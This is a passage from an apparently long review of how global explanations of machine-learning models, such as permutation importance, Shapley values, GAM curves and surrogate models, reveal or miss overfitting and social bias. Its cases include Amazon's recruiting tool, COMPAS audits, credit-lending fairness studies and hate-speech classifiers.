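| Importance of earlier returns | 18 points | 15 points |

The customer number is the more important input on the training data and worthless on the test data. The gap of 28 points already showed that the model overfits, and comparing the two columns shows which input is responsible. (Real cases are less tidy, because several inputs usually share the blame.)

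The customer number can do harm even when its importance on the test data is zero. The tree still splits on it, which sends some new customers down the wrong branch. Shuffling only swaps one meaningless number for another, so the error stays at 30%. The shop would have to retrain the model without the number to find out whether it does better.

In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) demonstrate the same thing with pure noise. They trained a model made of many small trees on 20 random inputs to predict a target unrelated to any of them. The training set was small, so the model overfitted. Permutation importance on test data showed all 20 inputs to be irrelevant. This is correct, since none of them helps predict the target, but it doesn't show which ones the model uses. The researchers used Shapley values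 to find that out.

### Sharing out the output

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, give the standard formula for input *j* out of *n*:

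$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*U* is the set of all inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the inputs in *S* keep this person's values and the others take values from randomly drawn cases. In words, you reveal the person's inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when you reveal input *j*, and average that change over all possible orders.

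Suppose the shop's model predicts a 50% chance of a return on average and 100% for one customer. It predicts 80% with only the customer number fixed, and 60% with only the earlier returns fixed. The customer number adds 30 points if it is fixed first and 40 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 35 points. Earlier returns add 10 points if fixed first and 20 if fixed second, so their Shapley value is 15 points. The two values add up to 50 points, the difference between this customer's prediction and the average prediction.

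An input's global score is the average absolute value of its Shapley values over all cases. Using absolute values keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out. In the noise experiment, this score identified the inputs that the model was using. Shapley values measure how far an input moves the output, whether or not the move is in the right direction. A high Shapley score with no permutation importance on new cases is therefore a good reason to suspect that the model has overfitted to that input.

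This pattern only suggests overfitting, though. Two inputs that carry the same information can also produce it, because the model can rely on one when you shuffle the other. Molnar and colleagues also warn that shuffling related inputs creates unrealistic cases, such as a customer with no earlier orders and five earlier returns, and the model's errors on those cases may mean little.

Sparse data also limit what this method can show about a single page. A fifth of the Facebook volunteers would make a test set of about 11,700 people, of whom about 36 like a page of average popularity. Shuffling that page changes the inputs of about 72 people. Even if all 72 predictions went from right to wrong, the error would rise by only 0.6 percentage points. Real effects would be much smaller and hard to distinguish from chance. Shuffling a whole group of pages at once would affect more people, but it would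 only show that the overfitting lies somewhere in the group.

### Why identifiers score so high

Models built from decision trees come with a score that takes less computation, called impurity importance. It adds up how much the splits on an input reduce the Gini index across all trees, measured on the training cases. According to *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020), it is the default in most random forest software.

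Impurity importance favours inputs with many distinct values. A tree can split a yes-or-no input in only one way, but it can split an input with 1,000 distinct values in 999 ways, and the tree-building program picks whichever split works best on the training data. Even if all the splits are useless, the best of 999 will usually look better than a single one. The tree can also keep splitting on the same input further down, until each customer is in a separate group and the impurity is zero. The problem therefore gets worse with depth, as Li, Wang and Basu (2019) prove for single trees in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*.

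Loecher's example is a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic* from age, sex, ticket class and passenger number. Impurity importance gave the passenger number a high score. A related score, based on how the prediction changes along each branch, remained sizeable even after Loecher had shuffled the passenger numbers so that they carried no real information. Permutation importance did not have this problem, because in random forests it is usually calculated on "out-of-bag" cases, which were not used to train a given tree.

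Shapley values also gave the passenger number a high score. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) recommends calculating them on a separate set of cases, because the training data would inflate the scores of memorised inputs. This is sensible, but Loecher's results suggest it may not be enough. On the *Titanic* data, the passenger number kept its score even when Loecher used only out-of-bag cases, because the trees still split on it and those splits still change the output. The score disappeared only after Loecher multiplied each Shapley value by the true outcome before averaging, so that an input scores well only if it tends to raise the prediction for people who did survive.

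*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes a formal test along similar lines. You check whether an input's Shapley values help predict the true outcomes in new cases after adjusting for the other inputs. If they don't, the model may be using the input, but what it learned about that input doesn't carry over to new cases.

In one of Loecher's simulations, five of 50 inputs affected the outcome and the rest were noise, most of it with many distinct values. Impurity importance ranked a real input above a noise input only 10% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Permutation importance did so 65% of the time and Shapley values 66%. A corrected impurity score did best, at 92%. It also counts the out-of-bag cases, so a question adds little to the score if it separates only the cases used to train the tree. The signals were weak and the trees very deep, so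 these figures are probably worse than usual. Even so, permutation importance, which handled the passenger number well, can have trouble when the real effects are small.

Loecher treats the high scores for useless inputs as a bias to remove, which is right if you want to know what affects survival. But someone checking for overfitting wants to know that the model uses the passenger number. A score from the training data helps with this, as long as it is compared with a score from new cases.

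### Curves with jagged edges

These scores give one number per input, so they cannot show that a model has overfitted only part of an input's range, whereas a curve can. The readable model of the pneumonia patients is a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input. As *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022) points out, these curves describe exactly how the model computes its predictions.

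Software often divides an input into ranges, and the curve has one step for each. Suppose that 20% of customers return their orders, whatever their age. In an age range with 1,000 customers, the observed rate will usually be within 2.5 points of 20%. In a range with ten customers, one extra return raises the rate by ten points. If a curve is smooth where there are many cases and jagged where there are few, the jagged part probably reflects noise, as with the dip in risk for pneumonia patients over 100. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) mentions the common countermeasure of penalising the number of steps during training.

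You can draw similar curves for a black-box model by setting one input to each of its values in turn, for all cases, and plotting the average output. Molnar and colleagues did this for three models trained on artificial data, where they knew the true curves. The random forest had a low training error and a much higher test error, and its curves were noisy, especially at both ends of each input's range. A support vector machine, another standard method, had low errors on both sets, and its curves were closest to the true ones. The random forest's curves were consistent with the gap between its training and test errors, and they also showed where it was overfitting, but this was one example, chosen to illustrate the point.

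A jagged curve can also be correct. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted GAMs to the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients. One input measured how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, and two of the three most accurate GAMs showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Doctors often skip this measurement for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. The drop therefore looks like noise but is a real pattern in the records, though it is medically useless. The third GAM used splines, which are smooth curves, and could not represent the drop, so its curve was distorted from 300 to 600 instead.

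The curve for blood pressure is harder to judge. A tree-based GAM showed dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above such round numbers. But when they replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones from a smooth model, tree-based GAMs still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, neither of which was in the smooth model. The explanation about doctors may be right, but a jump in a tree-based curve may come from the model rather than from a real change in risk.

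### Same accuracy, different stories

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways of fitting GAMs on ten data sets. The four best-known accurate methods had average AUCs between 86.4% and 86.6%, so test performance gives almost no reason to choose between them, even though their curves could differ a great deal.

One of the data sets covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records whether they reoffended. Three GAMs had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5% on this data. Race affects the predicted risk in two of them, but in the third, which was very slightly the most accurate, the curve for race is almost flat. In one of the first two, risk rises steeply with the length of a defendant's stay in custody, while in the other the length of stay makes no difference.

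At each training step, the GAM with the flat curve for race updates the curve of whichever input reduces the error most, so a few strong inputs can account for effects that would otherwise be assigned to weaker ones. A version that updates the inputs' curves in turn showed a much larger effect of race with practically the same accuracy. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the records contain no racial pattern, because the model may have captured the pattern through other inputs. The same problem can arise with other models. *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning* (2026), which ranks inputs by their average absolute Shapley values, warns that models of comparable accuracy need not agree on which inputs matter.

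Chang and colleagues also refitted each GAM on random halves of the training data. Some methods followed the patterns in the data closely but gave quite different predictions from one half to the next. Others gave more consistent predictions but missed more of the patterns. Overfitting is strong dependence on the particular training sample, so two models with the same test score can overfit to different degrees. Refitting a model on different samples and plotting the curves together would show which bends recur.

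A smooth curve can also be unreliable. The splines extended their curves overconfidently into regions with few cases. A reader looking for jagged edges as a sign of overfitting might therefore trust the part of the curve with the least data behind it.

### When the explanation overfits

A surrogate learns from data too, so it can overfit the model it is supposed to describe. A lookup table that lists 800 training customers with the label the model gave each of them has 100% fidelity on those customers. It has no entry for a new customer, and if it defaults to the more common label, it might match the model only 60% of the time. Such a table is not an explanation, but a large set of rules can come close to being one, particularly with behavioural data, where hardly any two people have the same record. Ramon and colleagues note that rule learners are prone to overfitting when there are many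 inputs. Fidelity is only worth reporting for people whose records were not used to build the rules, and this is how they measured it.

Instability can also come from the explanation itself. In Ramon and colleagues' stability test, the same trained model produced all the labels, so the model's overfitting cannot explain why the rules changed from sample to sample.

To measure how much the model itself depends on its sample, you also have to retrain it. Zhu and colleagues retrained trees and random forests 100 times on resampled data and recorded how far each input's Shapley value moved for each person. They wanted a substitute that takes less computation, and theirs adds a few hypothetical training cases with unknown labels. If three of the five cases at the end of a branch are positive, two more cases could put the true share anywhere between 3/7 and 5/7, or 43% and 71%. With 300 positives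 out of 500, two more cases could hardly move it from 60%. The method carries this uncertainty through to the Shapley values, so each becomes a range.

The widths of the ranges correlated strongly with the results of retraining for random forests (0.80 to 0.92) and less strongly for single trees (0.36 to 0.57). Wide ranges tend to come from branches with few cases, which are also where trees fit noise. But the ranges were not much better than ordinary Shapley values at identifying useless inputs. In a simulation much like Loecher's, the lower ends of the ranges ranked a real input above a noise input 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ordinary Shapley values and 85% for out-of-bag Shapley values. With only five repetitions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

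### An idea with few tests

Finding overfitting is the least tested of the three uses of global explanations. Ramon and colleagues write in their spending study that explanations can reveal weaknesses caused by overfitting, but they cite no experiment to support this. No published experiment seems to have directly compared explanations with the gap between training and test accuracy and shown that explanations detect overfitting or memorisation better. Several recent studies address related questions.

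Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, propose a new sign of overfitting. For each training case, they tried 1,000 small random changes to the inputs and counted how many flipped the model's label. An overfitted model bends the boundary between labels around individual cases, so more cases should lie close to that boundary. On two small data sets, about drinking water and air quality, flips became more common as training accuracy rose and were less common in networks trained with dropout, a standard protection against overfitting.

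However, the researchers compared flips with training accuracy, not with the gap between training and test accuracy. A model that gives everybody the same label has no flips, so ordinary learning is bound to produce some. The result is also a single number for the whole model, so it doesn't show the developer where the overfitting is.

Another line of work does address where the overfitting is. It breaks a network's output for one case into the effects of combinations of inputs, such as the four words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs", which together suggest heavy rain. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, found that networks first learn simple combinations and then increasingly complex ones, which carry over less well to new cases. The complex ones start to appear at about the time the gap between training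 and test loss opens. They also argue that overfitting starts at different times for different training cases, which a single overall gap cannot show.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, later separated the combinations that carry over to new data from those that do not, in image networks and in a version of BERT trained on film reviews. The combinations that appeared during overfitting were mostly of medium size. But they used the loss gap to decide when overfitting had begun, so their results cannot show that the combinations detect overfitting better than the loss gap does. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the network's output with every possible subset of the inputs hidden. That is 1,024 outputs for the ten image patches they used and $2^{170}$ for a person with 170 likes.

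*Interpreting and Disentangling Feature Components of Various Complexity from DNNs* (2020) uses Shapley values to divide the difference between test and training loss among components of a network's internal signal. This comes closest to measuring how much of the overfitting each component causes, but the components are not inputs that a shopkeeper or psychologist would recognise.

Memorisation can be hard to detect even when researchers have caused it deliberately. *Beyond Compression* (2026) trained language models from three families on the same 200 items 10 or 20 times, then checked for memorisation with three kinds of probe, none of them a global explanation. Two tested the models' output, but the results were too noisy to use. The third was used to try to distinguish the 200 items from 200 unseen ones by how the model processed them. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.65, where guessing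 scores 0.5.

A proper test of explanations would need to know which cases a model has memorised. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models, uses a definition that would provide this:

$$\text{mem}(x, y) = P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{trained with } (x,y)) - P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{trained without } (x,y))$$

If a model labels a customer correctly 95% of the time when that customer is in the training data and 40% of the time otherwise, the customer's memorisation score is 0.55. An experimenter could plant memorised customers like this one and count how many a reader finds with and without the explanation. Exact scores take a lot of computation, because they require retraining the model without each case in turn. The image study used an approximation, and only for the hardest 5% of its training cases.

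## How does a global explanation expose social bias, and when does it miss it?

Researchers have tested explanations on social bias far more often than on overfitting. Social bias covers three faults, and each requires different evidence to detect. A lender's model may use a protected attribute directly, for example by lowering every woman's score. It may have no gender column but use a proxy, such as purchases that mostly women make. Or it may be wrong about women more often than about men, whatever inputs it uses.

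A global explanation that describes the model well will usually show when the model uses gender directly, because gender will appear in a rule or have its own curve. It may list a proxy for gender, but the reader has to recognise it as one. It can't show unequal errors on its own, because it describes only the model's outputs, and finding an error means comparing an output with what really happened.

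### When many pages add up to gender

A model can infer gender from data such as Facebook likes, so deleting the gender column removes very little information about gender. In the Flemish Facebook data that Ramon and colleagues used, 68% of the 6,733 users were men, so labelling everybody male would be wrong about 2,183 people. A logistic regression on the users' likes was right 85% of the time, which left only 995 errors, and it found roughly 77% of the women.

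Few of the pages need to look feminine. Suppose that certain pages are each twice as popular among women as among men, and that within each gender, liking one says nothing about liking another. For a user who likes *k* of them, the odds of being a woman are

$$\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})} = \frac{0.32}{0.68} \times 2^k$$

With one such page the probability is 48%, which wouldn't alarm anyone. With two it is 65%, and with five it is 94%.

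Suppose a company uses these likes to decide who sees an advertisement for well-paid jobs, and most of the people who clicked in the past were men. The model can learn to pass over women, and a summary of it might list interior design, cooking and phones but not gender. Grouping pages into metafeatures may make the bias easier to spot, depending on what the groups are called. A reader would probably notice the group that Ramon and colleagues named "Female media" but might overlook "Interior design" because it seems harmless.

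Combinations of inputs are even harder to spot. For example, half of the men and half of the women might like each of two pages, with every woman liking both or neither and every man liking exactly one. Neither page alone reveals anything about gender, but together they reveal it perfectly. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that existing tools can rate single inputs but cannot directly identify combinations that a complex model has built.

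### Two checks that don't depend on suspicion

An auditor can compare the groups directly. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define the gap between groups *i* and *j* as

$$\mu_{i,j} = E[h(X) \mid X \in Z_i] - E[h(X) \mid X \in Z_j]$$

Here *h*(*X*) is the model's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and $Z_i$ is the set of people in group *i*. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. With more than two groups, the auditor reports the largest gap between any pair. Ajarra and Basu keep the sign, so the auditor can also see which group the model favours.

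This check works however hard the model's proxies are to spot, but it requires data on who belongs to which group. A gap in approval rates may also have an acceptable cause, such as a difference in the groups' ability to repay, so somebody still has to decide which differences are unfair.

The other check is to train a small model to predict gender from the inputs in the summary. In the Flemish data, inputs that predict gender correctly 69% of the time are barely better than guessing that everybody is a man, while inputs that reach 80% could easily act as proxies. Testing the inputs together is important because of combinations like the one above. A high score shows only that the inputs could stand in for gender, so an auditor would still have to check whether the model uses them that way. A low score covers only the inputs in the summary, and the rules for the Facebook model left much of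 its behaviour unexplained.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the best-known case of bias in a hiring model. According to five people familiar with the project, a team at Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and places, and each recognised about 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

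Amazon's models marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Almost anyone reading a list of important words would object to "women's". The name of a college would alert only readers who knew it was a women's college, and "executed" would probably alert nobody. Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said this didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways.

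Dastin doesn't explain how the bias came to light, reporting only that by 2015 the company "realized" that the scores were not gender-neutral. Someone may have read the words' weights, or compared the scores of men and women and then looked for the cause. The story is still often told as a success for looking inside models. Ramon and colleagues mention it in their study of spending data when they argue that explanations can help to audit models for bias, which may be right, but this case is weak support for it.

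Amazon may have ended the project for reasons other than bias. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Dastin's sources said the technology was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### Comparing a copy with real outcomes

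*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) includes real outcomes in the explanation. The method needs a table of each person's inputs, the black-box model's score and what happened later. The auditor doesn't have to send the model new cases, which is useful when a company keeps its model secret.

The researchers train two additive models of the kind that Caruana's team had fitted to the pneumonia records, with one curve per input. The mimic model learns to copy the score, and the outcome model learns to predict what really happened to the same people. For each value of an input, they subtract one curve from the other:

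$$d_i(x_i) = s_i(x_i) - o_i(x_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the mimic model's curve and $o_i$ is the outcome model's. If the difference is positive, the score assigns that value more risk than the outcomes support. On the log-odds scale, a difference of 0.2 for one group means that the score overstates that group's odds by about 22%, since $e^{0.2}$ is 1.22. Some scores need rescaling first. For example, a risk score from the Chicago police was barely related to the real risk below 350 points, but rose sharply with it above that. To avoid mistaking noise for a difference, the researchers retrain both models on many splits of the data and calculate a confidence interval.

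They began with scores whose workings they knew at least in part. One gives people stopped by the New York police three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in their clothing. The mimic model, trained on 126,457 stops, recovered these weights and gave the other inputs none. The Chicago score estimates a person's chance of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 inputs and said that the score uses only eight of them, which do not include race or sex. The mimic model's curves for the other eight were flat, although the outcome model made some use of them.

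The researchers then examined COMPAS, a secret score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and whose fairness is still in dispute. They had records on fewer than 7,000 people from Broward County. The two curves for the number of earlier offences matched closely. Compared with the recorded outcomes, the score overstated risk for African Americans and women, and understated it for white defendants, men, and 18- and 19-year-olds. Tan and colleagues warn that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination against African Americans, in which case the score could overstate their true risk by more than it appears.

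Another weakness of the COMPAS result is that COMPAS may use an important input that is missing from the auditor's table. The researchers tested for this by comparing the errors of the mimic and outcome models, which should tend to be largest for the same people if such an input is missing. The errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. No copy of COMPAS, not even a random forest, came closer than about two points on its ten-point scale, and adding 3,000 more people hardly helped.

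The curve for race may therefore reflect the effect of another variable. If COMPAS used answers to a question that is missing from the table, and those answers differed by race, the mimic model's curve for race would include part of their effect. The curves are evidence that COMPAS scores differ by race more than the outcomes and the recorded inputs can explain, but they do not establish that COMPAS uses race as an input.

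### Why a flat curve for race can mislead

Tan and colleagues include race and gender as inputs to the mimic model, even if the black-box model never had them. They argue that deleting such inputs only makes bias harder to detect and correct, because the bias spreads across all the inputs that correlate with them. This seems right. But a flat curve for race in the mimic model doesn't rule out racial bias in the black-box model, although they suggest it indicates there is none. Other inputs can carry the pattern instead, as in the GAMs fitted to defendants' records.

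Suppose a score adds two points for living in the north of a city, where 90% of one racial group and 10% of another live. If the auditor's table includes the district, the mimic model can copy the score perfectly by adding two points for the north and none for race. The curve for race is then flat, although the average scores of the two groups differ by 1.6 points. If the district is missing from the table, this difference appears in the curve for race.

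In Chicago, the flat curve for race supports the police's statement that race was not an input, but it does not show whether people of different races received similar scores. To check that, an auditor would also have to compare the average scores of people of each race, or refit the mimic model without the suspected proxies.

### Knowing the cause without having a repair

Explanation tools have probably had their most practical test in consumer lending. FinRegLab, a US non-profit, worked with Stanford researchers to evaluate tools from seven companies and several open-source ones, including Shapley values and permutation importance. The researchers applied the tools to credit-card models ranging from a logistic regression with just over 40 inputs to a neural network with several hundred.

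The researchers first tested whether the tools identified the right inputs, by changing the values of the inputs that a tool ranked as important and measuring how far the predictions moved. With the best tools, these inputs moved the predictions more than randomly chosen inputs or close correlates did, while with the worst tools the predictions sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. Similar tests found that some tools could identify inputs with a relatively large effect on the gap between groups. Even good tools gave different results for single inputs in complex models, but their results agreed much more once the researchers combined related inputs. For example, they combined payments late by 30, 60 and 90 days into one category for late payment, much like a metafeature.

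The companies also tried to use this information to make the models fairer. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) reports that two of the proposed repairs dropped the inputs that the tools had linked most strongly to the gap. Surprisingly, dropping them did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the predictions considerably worse. One of the fairness measures was the adverse impact ratio, which divides the approval rate of a minority group by that of the majority. If a lender approved 45% of the minority group and 60% of the majority, the ratio would be 0.75.

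Automated searches did much better. One of them trained the model to keep two things small at the same time:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between groups}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness, so trying several values gives the lender a range of models to choose from. FinRegLab suggests that these methods worked better because they take more inputs into account. Proxies make this plausible, because when hundreds of inputs overlap, a model retrained without some of them can recover most of the lost information from the rest.

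The tools may have correctly identified which inputs drove the gap, since removing a few inputs may not help even when the diagnosis is correct. The study can't rule out that a more careful developer would have succeeded, because it had only two such proposals and both applied the tools' results mechanically.

### A fault with no input to blame

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a bias that a summary of a lending model's inputs would almost certainly miss. The study covers 79,251 personal loans that a large American online platform arranged in 2019. The platform's model could not use race or gender. Lenders are not allowed to collect this information for such loans, so the platform estimated it from borrowers' names for the study.

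If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return. Loans to men earned 8.3% a year and loans to women 9.1%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for the other racial groups. Women seem to have paid too much for their level of risk, and Black borrowers and men relatively little. The platform's attitude to risk doesn't explain this, because the platform was aiming for higher returns from Black borrowers and men than from most others.

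The likely cause is poor calibration. A model is well calibrated for a group if, for example, about 15% of members with a predicted risk of 15% go on to default. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, again without race or gender. It overestimated the risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. The lender's own model appears to have made the same errors, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white borrowers.

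This can happen even if none of the inputs is a proxy for group membership. The same income and payment history may go with a different risk in different groups, for instance because people in one group are more often able to borrow from relatives in an emergency. Somebody reading a summary of the model might approve of every line and miss the problem.

Adding race and gender to the model corrected the calibration but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so an accuracy test would hardly have revealed the miscalibration. The researchers estimated that approval rates would rise by 1.5 points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants. A global explanation of the corrected model would show that it uses race and gender, and many readers would think it was the more biased model. US law would not allow a lender to use the corrected model.

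### What US rules now require

For decades, US fair lending rules prohibited both disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. Coots and colleagues argue that the platform's pricing could have counted as disparate impact even if nobody intended it.

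The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, removed the "effects test" from its regulation with effect from 21 July 2026. According to the agency's notice on *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer-law organisation, objects that the change goes against 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, using a proxy can still count as disparate treatment, and the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws.

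The new federal rule puts more weight on whether a lender chose an input to stand in for race, and less on the model's effect. An explanation can draw attention to such an input, but it can't show what the lender intended. FinRegLab had already pointed out in 2023 that a program searching for the most accurate model differs from a developer who picks an input as a pretext. The pricing gap that Coots and colleagues found would now be harder to challenge under the rule, even if someone could explain the model.

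### Identity words in hate-speech detection

The largest set of experiments on explanations and bias concerns text. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether attribution scores can help to find biased predictions, choose the fairer of several models, and train fairer ones. It used five language models, including BERT and Qwen3-4B, to detect toxicity in two collections of online comments that mention race, gender or religion.

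They compared 16 ways of calculating attribution scores. For each comment, they looked only at words that identify a group, such as "Muslim" or "female", and took the score furthest from zero:

$$r(x) = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j} |a_j|$$

Here $a_j$ is the attribution score of identity word *j*. They call the result sensitive token reliance.

They measured bias by replacing the identity words with those of other groups and running the model again. The individual unfairness of a prediction is the difference between the model's original probability for its chosen label and the average probability after these replacements. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability that a comment about a Muslim is non-toxic. If the probability is 82% when the comment is about a Christian and 78% when it is about a Jew, the average after replacement is 80% and the individual unfairness is 10 percentage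 points.

The best scores correlated well with individual unfairness. One good method, occlusion, removes a word and records how the output changes. Other good methods measure how sensitive the output is to each of the numbers that represent a word, then combine the sizes of these effects. Versions that averaged positive and negative effects did much worse, because these can cancel out.

Wang and colleagues used one of these methods to score 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B about comments that mention race, then flagged the half with the highest scores. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the other. When they asked language models to judge the predictions instead, Qwen3-4B flagged only 86, which were fairer than average. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399, with an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

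This is a clear success, but perhaps not a surprising one, because the two measurements are similar enough that they ought to agree. Both measure how the model's output changes when an identity word is altered. Occlusion removes the word, while individual unfairness replaces it. An auditor who has a list of identity words could make the replacements directly. The method also depends on that list, so it would miss a model that identifies a group by its dialect or by the subjects people discuss.

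Choosing between models is closest to using a global explanation. Here Wang and colleagues averaged the local scores over 200 to 500 validation comments, giving each model one number for how much it relies on identity words. They then ranked seven versions of each BERT-type model and four of each larger model, most of which had some treatment to reduce bias. None of the 16 kinds of score predicted the fairest version as reliably as measuring individual unfairness on the same validation comments. For the larger models, this simpler measurement ranked the versions perfectly. (With only four versions, a random ranking would be perfect about 4% of the time.)

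The researchers suspect that treating a model for bias also changes how its attribution scores behave, so scores from different versions are no longer comparable. A change in confidence could be one cause. In many classifiers, the predicted probability is least sensitive to the inputs when it is close to 0% or 100%, so a version with more confident predictions may get lower scores without being fairer.

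Gaps in error rates between groups were even harder to predict. Neither the attribution scores nor the gaps on the validation comments ranked the models by their gaps on the test comments better than chance. A model's reliance on identity words can also fall while its errors become more uneven across groups. When the researchers added training comments with the identity words swapped, BERT's average individual unfairness for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the measure of how much its rate of missed toxic comments differed between groups rose from 10.04 to 18.45.

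Attribution scores were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words:

$$L = L_{task} + \alpha L_{debias}$$

The first term measures mistakes in detecting toxicity, the second is the average reliance on identity words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose the $\alpha$ that gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness on the validation comments. The penalty consistently made the rates of missed toxic comments more equal across groups, usually with little loss of accuracy, but it did not improve every measure of fairness for every group.

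A model trained this way might still be biased without the scores showing it. The researchers therefore repeated the first experiment on versions of BERT trained this way for race. Occlusion and most of the methods that combine the sizes of effects still identified the biased predictions. Scores based on attention, which measures how strongly BERT links words to each other, became much less informative, especially when the training had penalised those scores.

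### One feature for gender

All these methods start from words or inputs that somebody has listed. Sparse autoencoders might not need such a list, because a single feature could represent gender however many words reveal it.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies. Because all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, a held-out test from the same data couldn't show whether the classifier had learned profession or gender. On a balanced set of biographies, it identified the profession only about 62% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender.

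The researchers found the autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's output, and a person read examples of each to judge whether it related to gender. Switching off the gender features raised accuracy on the balanced set to about 88%. Further training without them raised it to 93%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. The person had to know that gender was irrelevant to the task, but needed no balanced training data. This is unusually good evidence that people can remove a bias by reading features and switching some off, though the researchers had planted an extreme bias, and gender is easy to recognise in biographies.

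Later work raises doubts about whether the autoencoder is necessary. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features with simpler methods on 113 data sets, and found no consistent advantage. The features helped reveal spurious correlations, but simple methods that used the language model's ordinary activations could reveal them too. The researchers did not repeat the biography experiment, so their results don't contradict it.

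### Comparing groups inside the model

You can also compare a model's performance across groups without naming any features. *Investigation of behavioral Differences* (Cock, Saltini and colleagues, 2024) did this with two models that use students' clicks to predict who needs help. The first used data from 254 students who worked with a chemistry simulation, and it performed similarly for both language regions. The second used data from 1,746 students in two countries who played a tug-of-war game. Its F1 score differed by more than 0.1 between the countries, although its AUC was almost the same for both.

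Cock and colleagues tested whether the numbers inside each model differed between demographic groups among students with the same level of understanding. In the fair model, they did not. In the biased model, they differed more between countries than between students who needed help and those who did not. The researchers conclude that the bias came mainly from differences in behaviour, and that the larger country was harder to predict because its struggling and successful students behaved too similarly. A group can therefore have this problem even when it makes up a large share of the data.

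The comparison rests on one fair model and one biased one. The game also had nearly seven times as many students, which makes small differences easier to detect, so part of the contrast may come from sample size. The paper is inconsistent about which country the biased model favours. The method can show that a model distinguishes between groups, but a teacher couldn't use it to learn which clicks are responsible.

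Ajarra and Basu's bias probes are meant to show where a gap between groups lies while revealing little else about the model. A bias probe is a learned function that describes how the model's decisions differ between members of different groups. The auditor chooses informative cases, collects the model's decisions on them, and gets an estimate of the overall gap and a description of the kinds of people for whom it is large or small. A surrogate can show how a model works, but it may also reveal a company's secrets. Estimating the gap directly gives a single number, which doesn't show where the gap is largest.

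Ajarra and Basu prove that, up to a constant factor, their method needs at most

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{DS + \log(4/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

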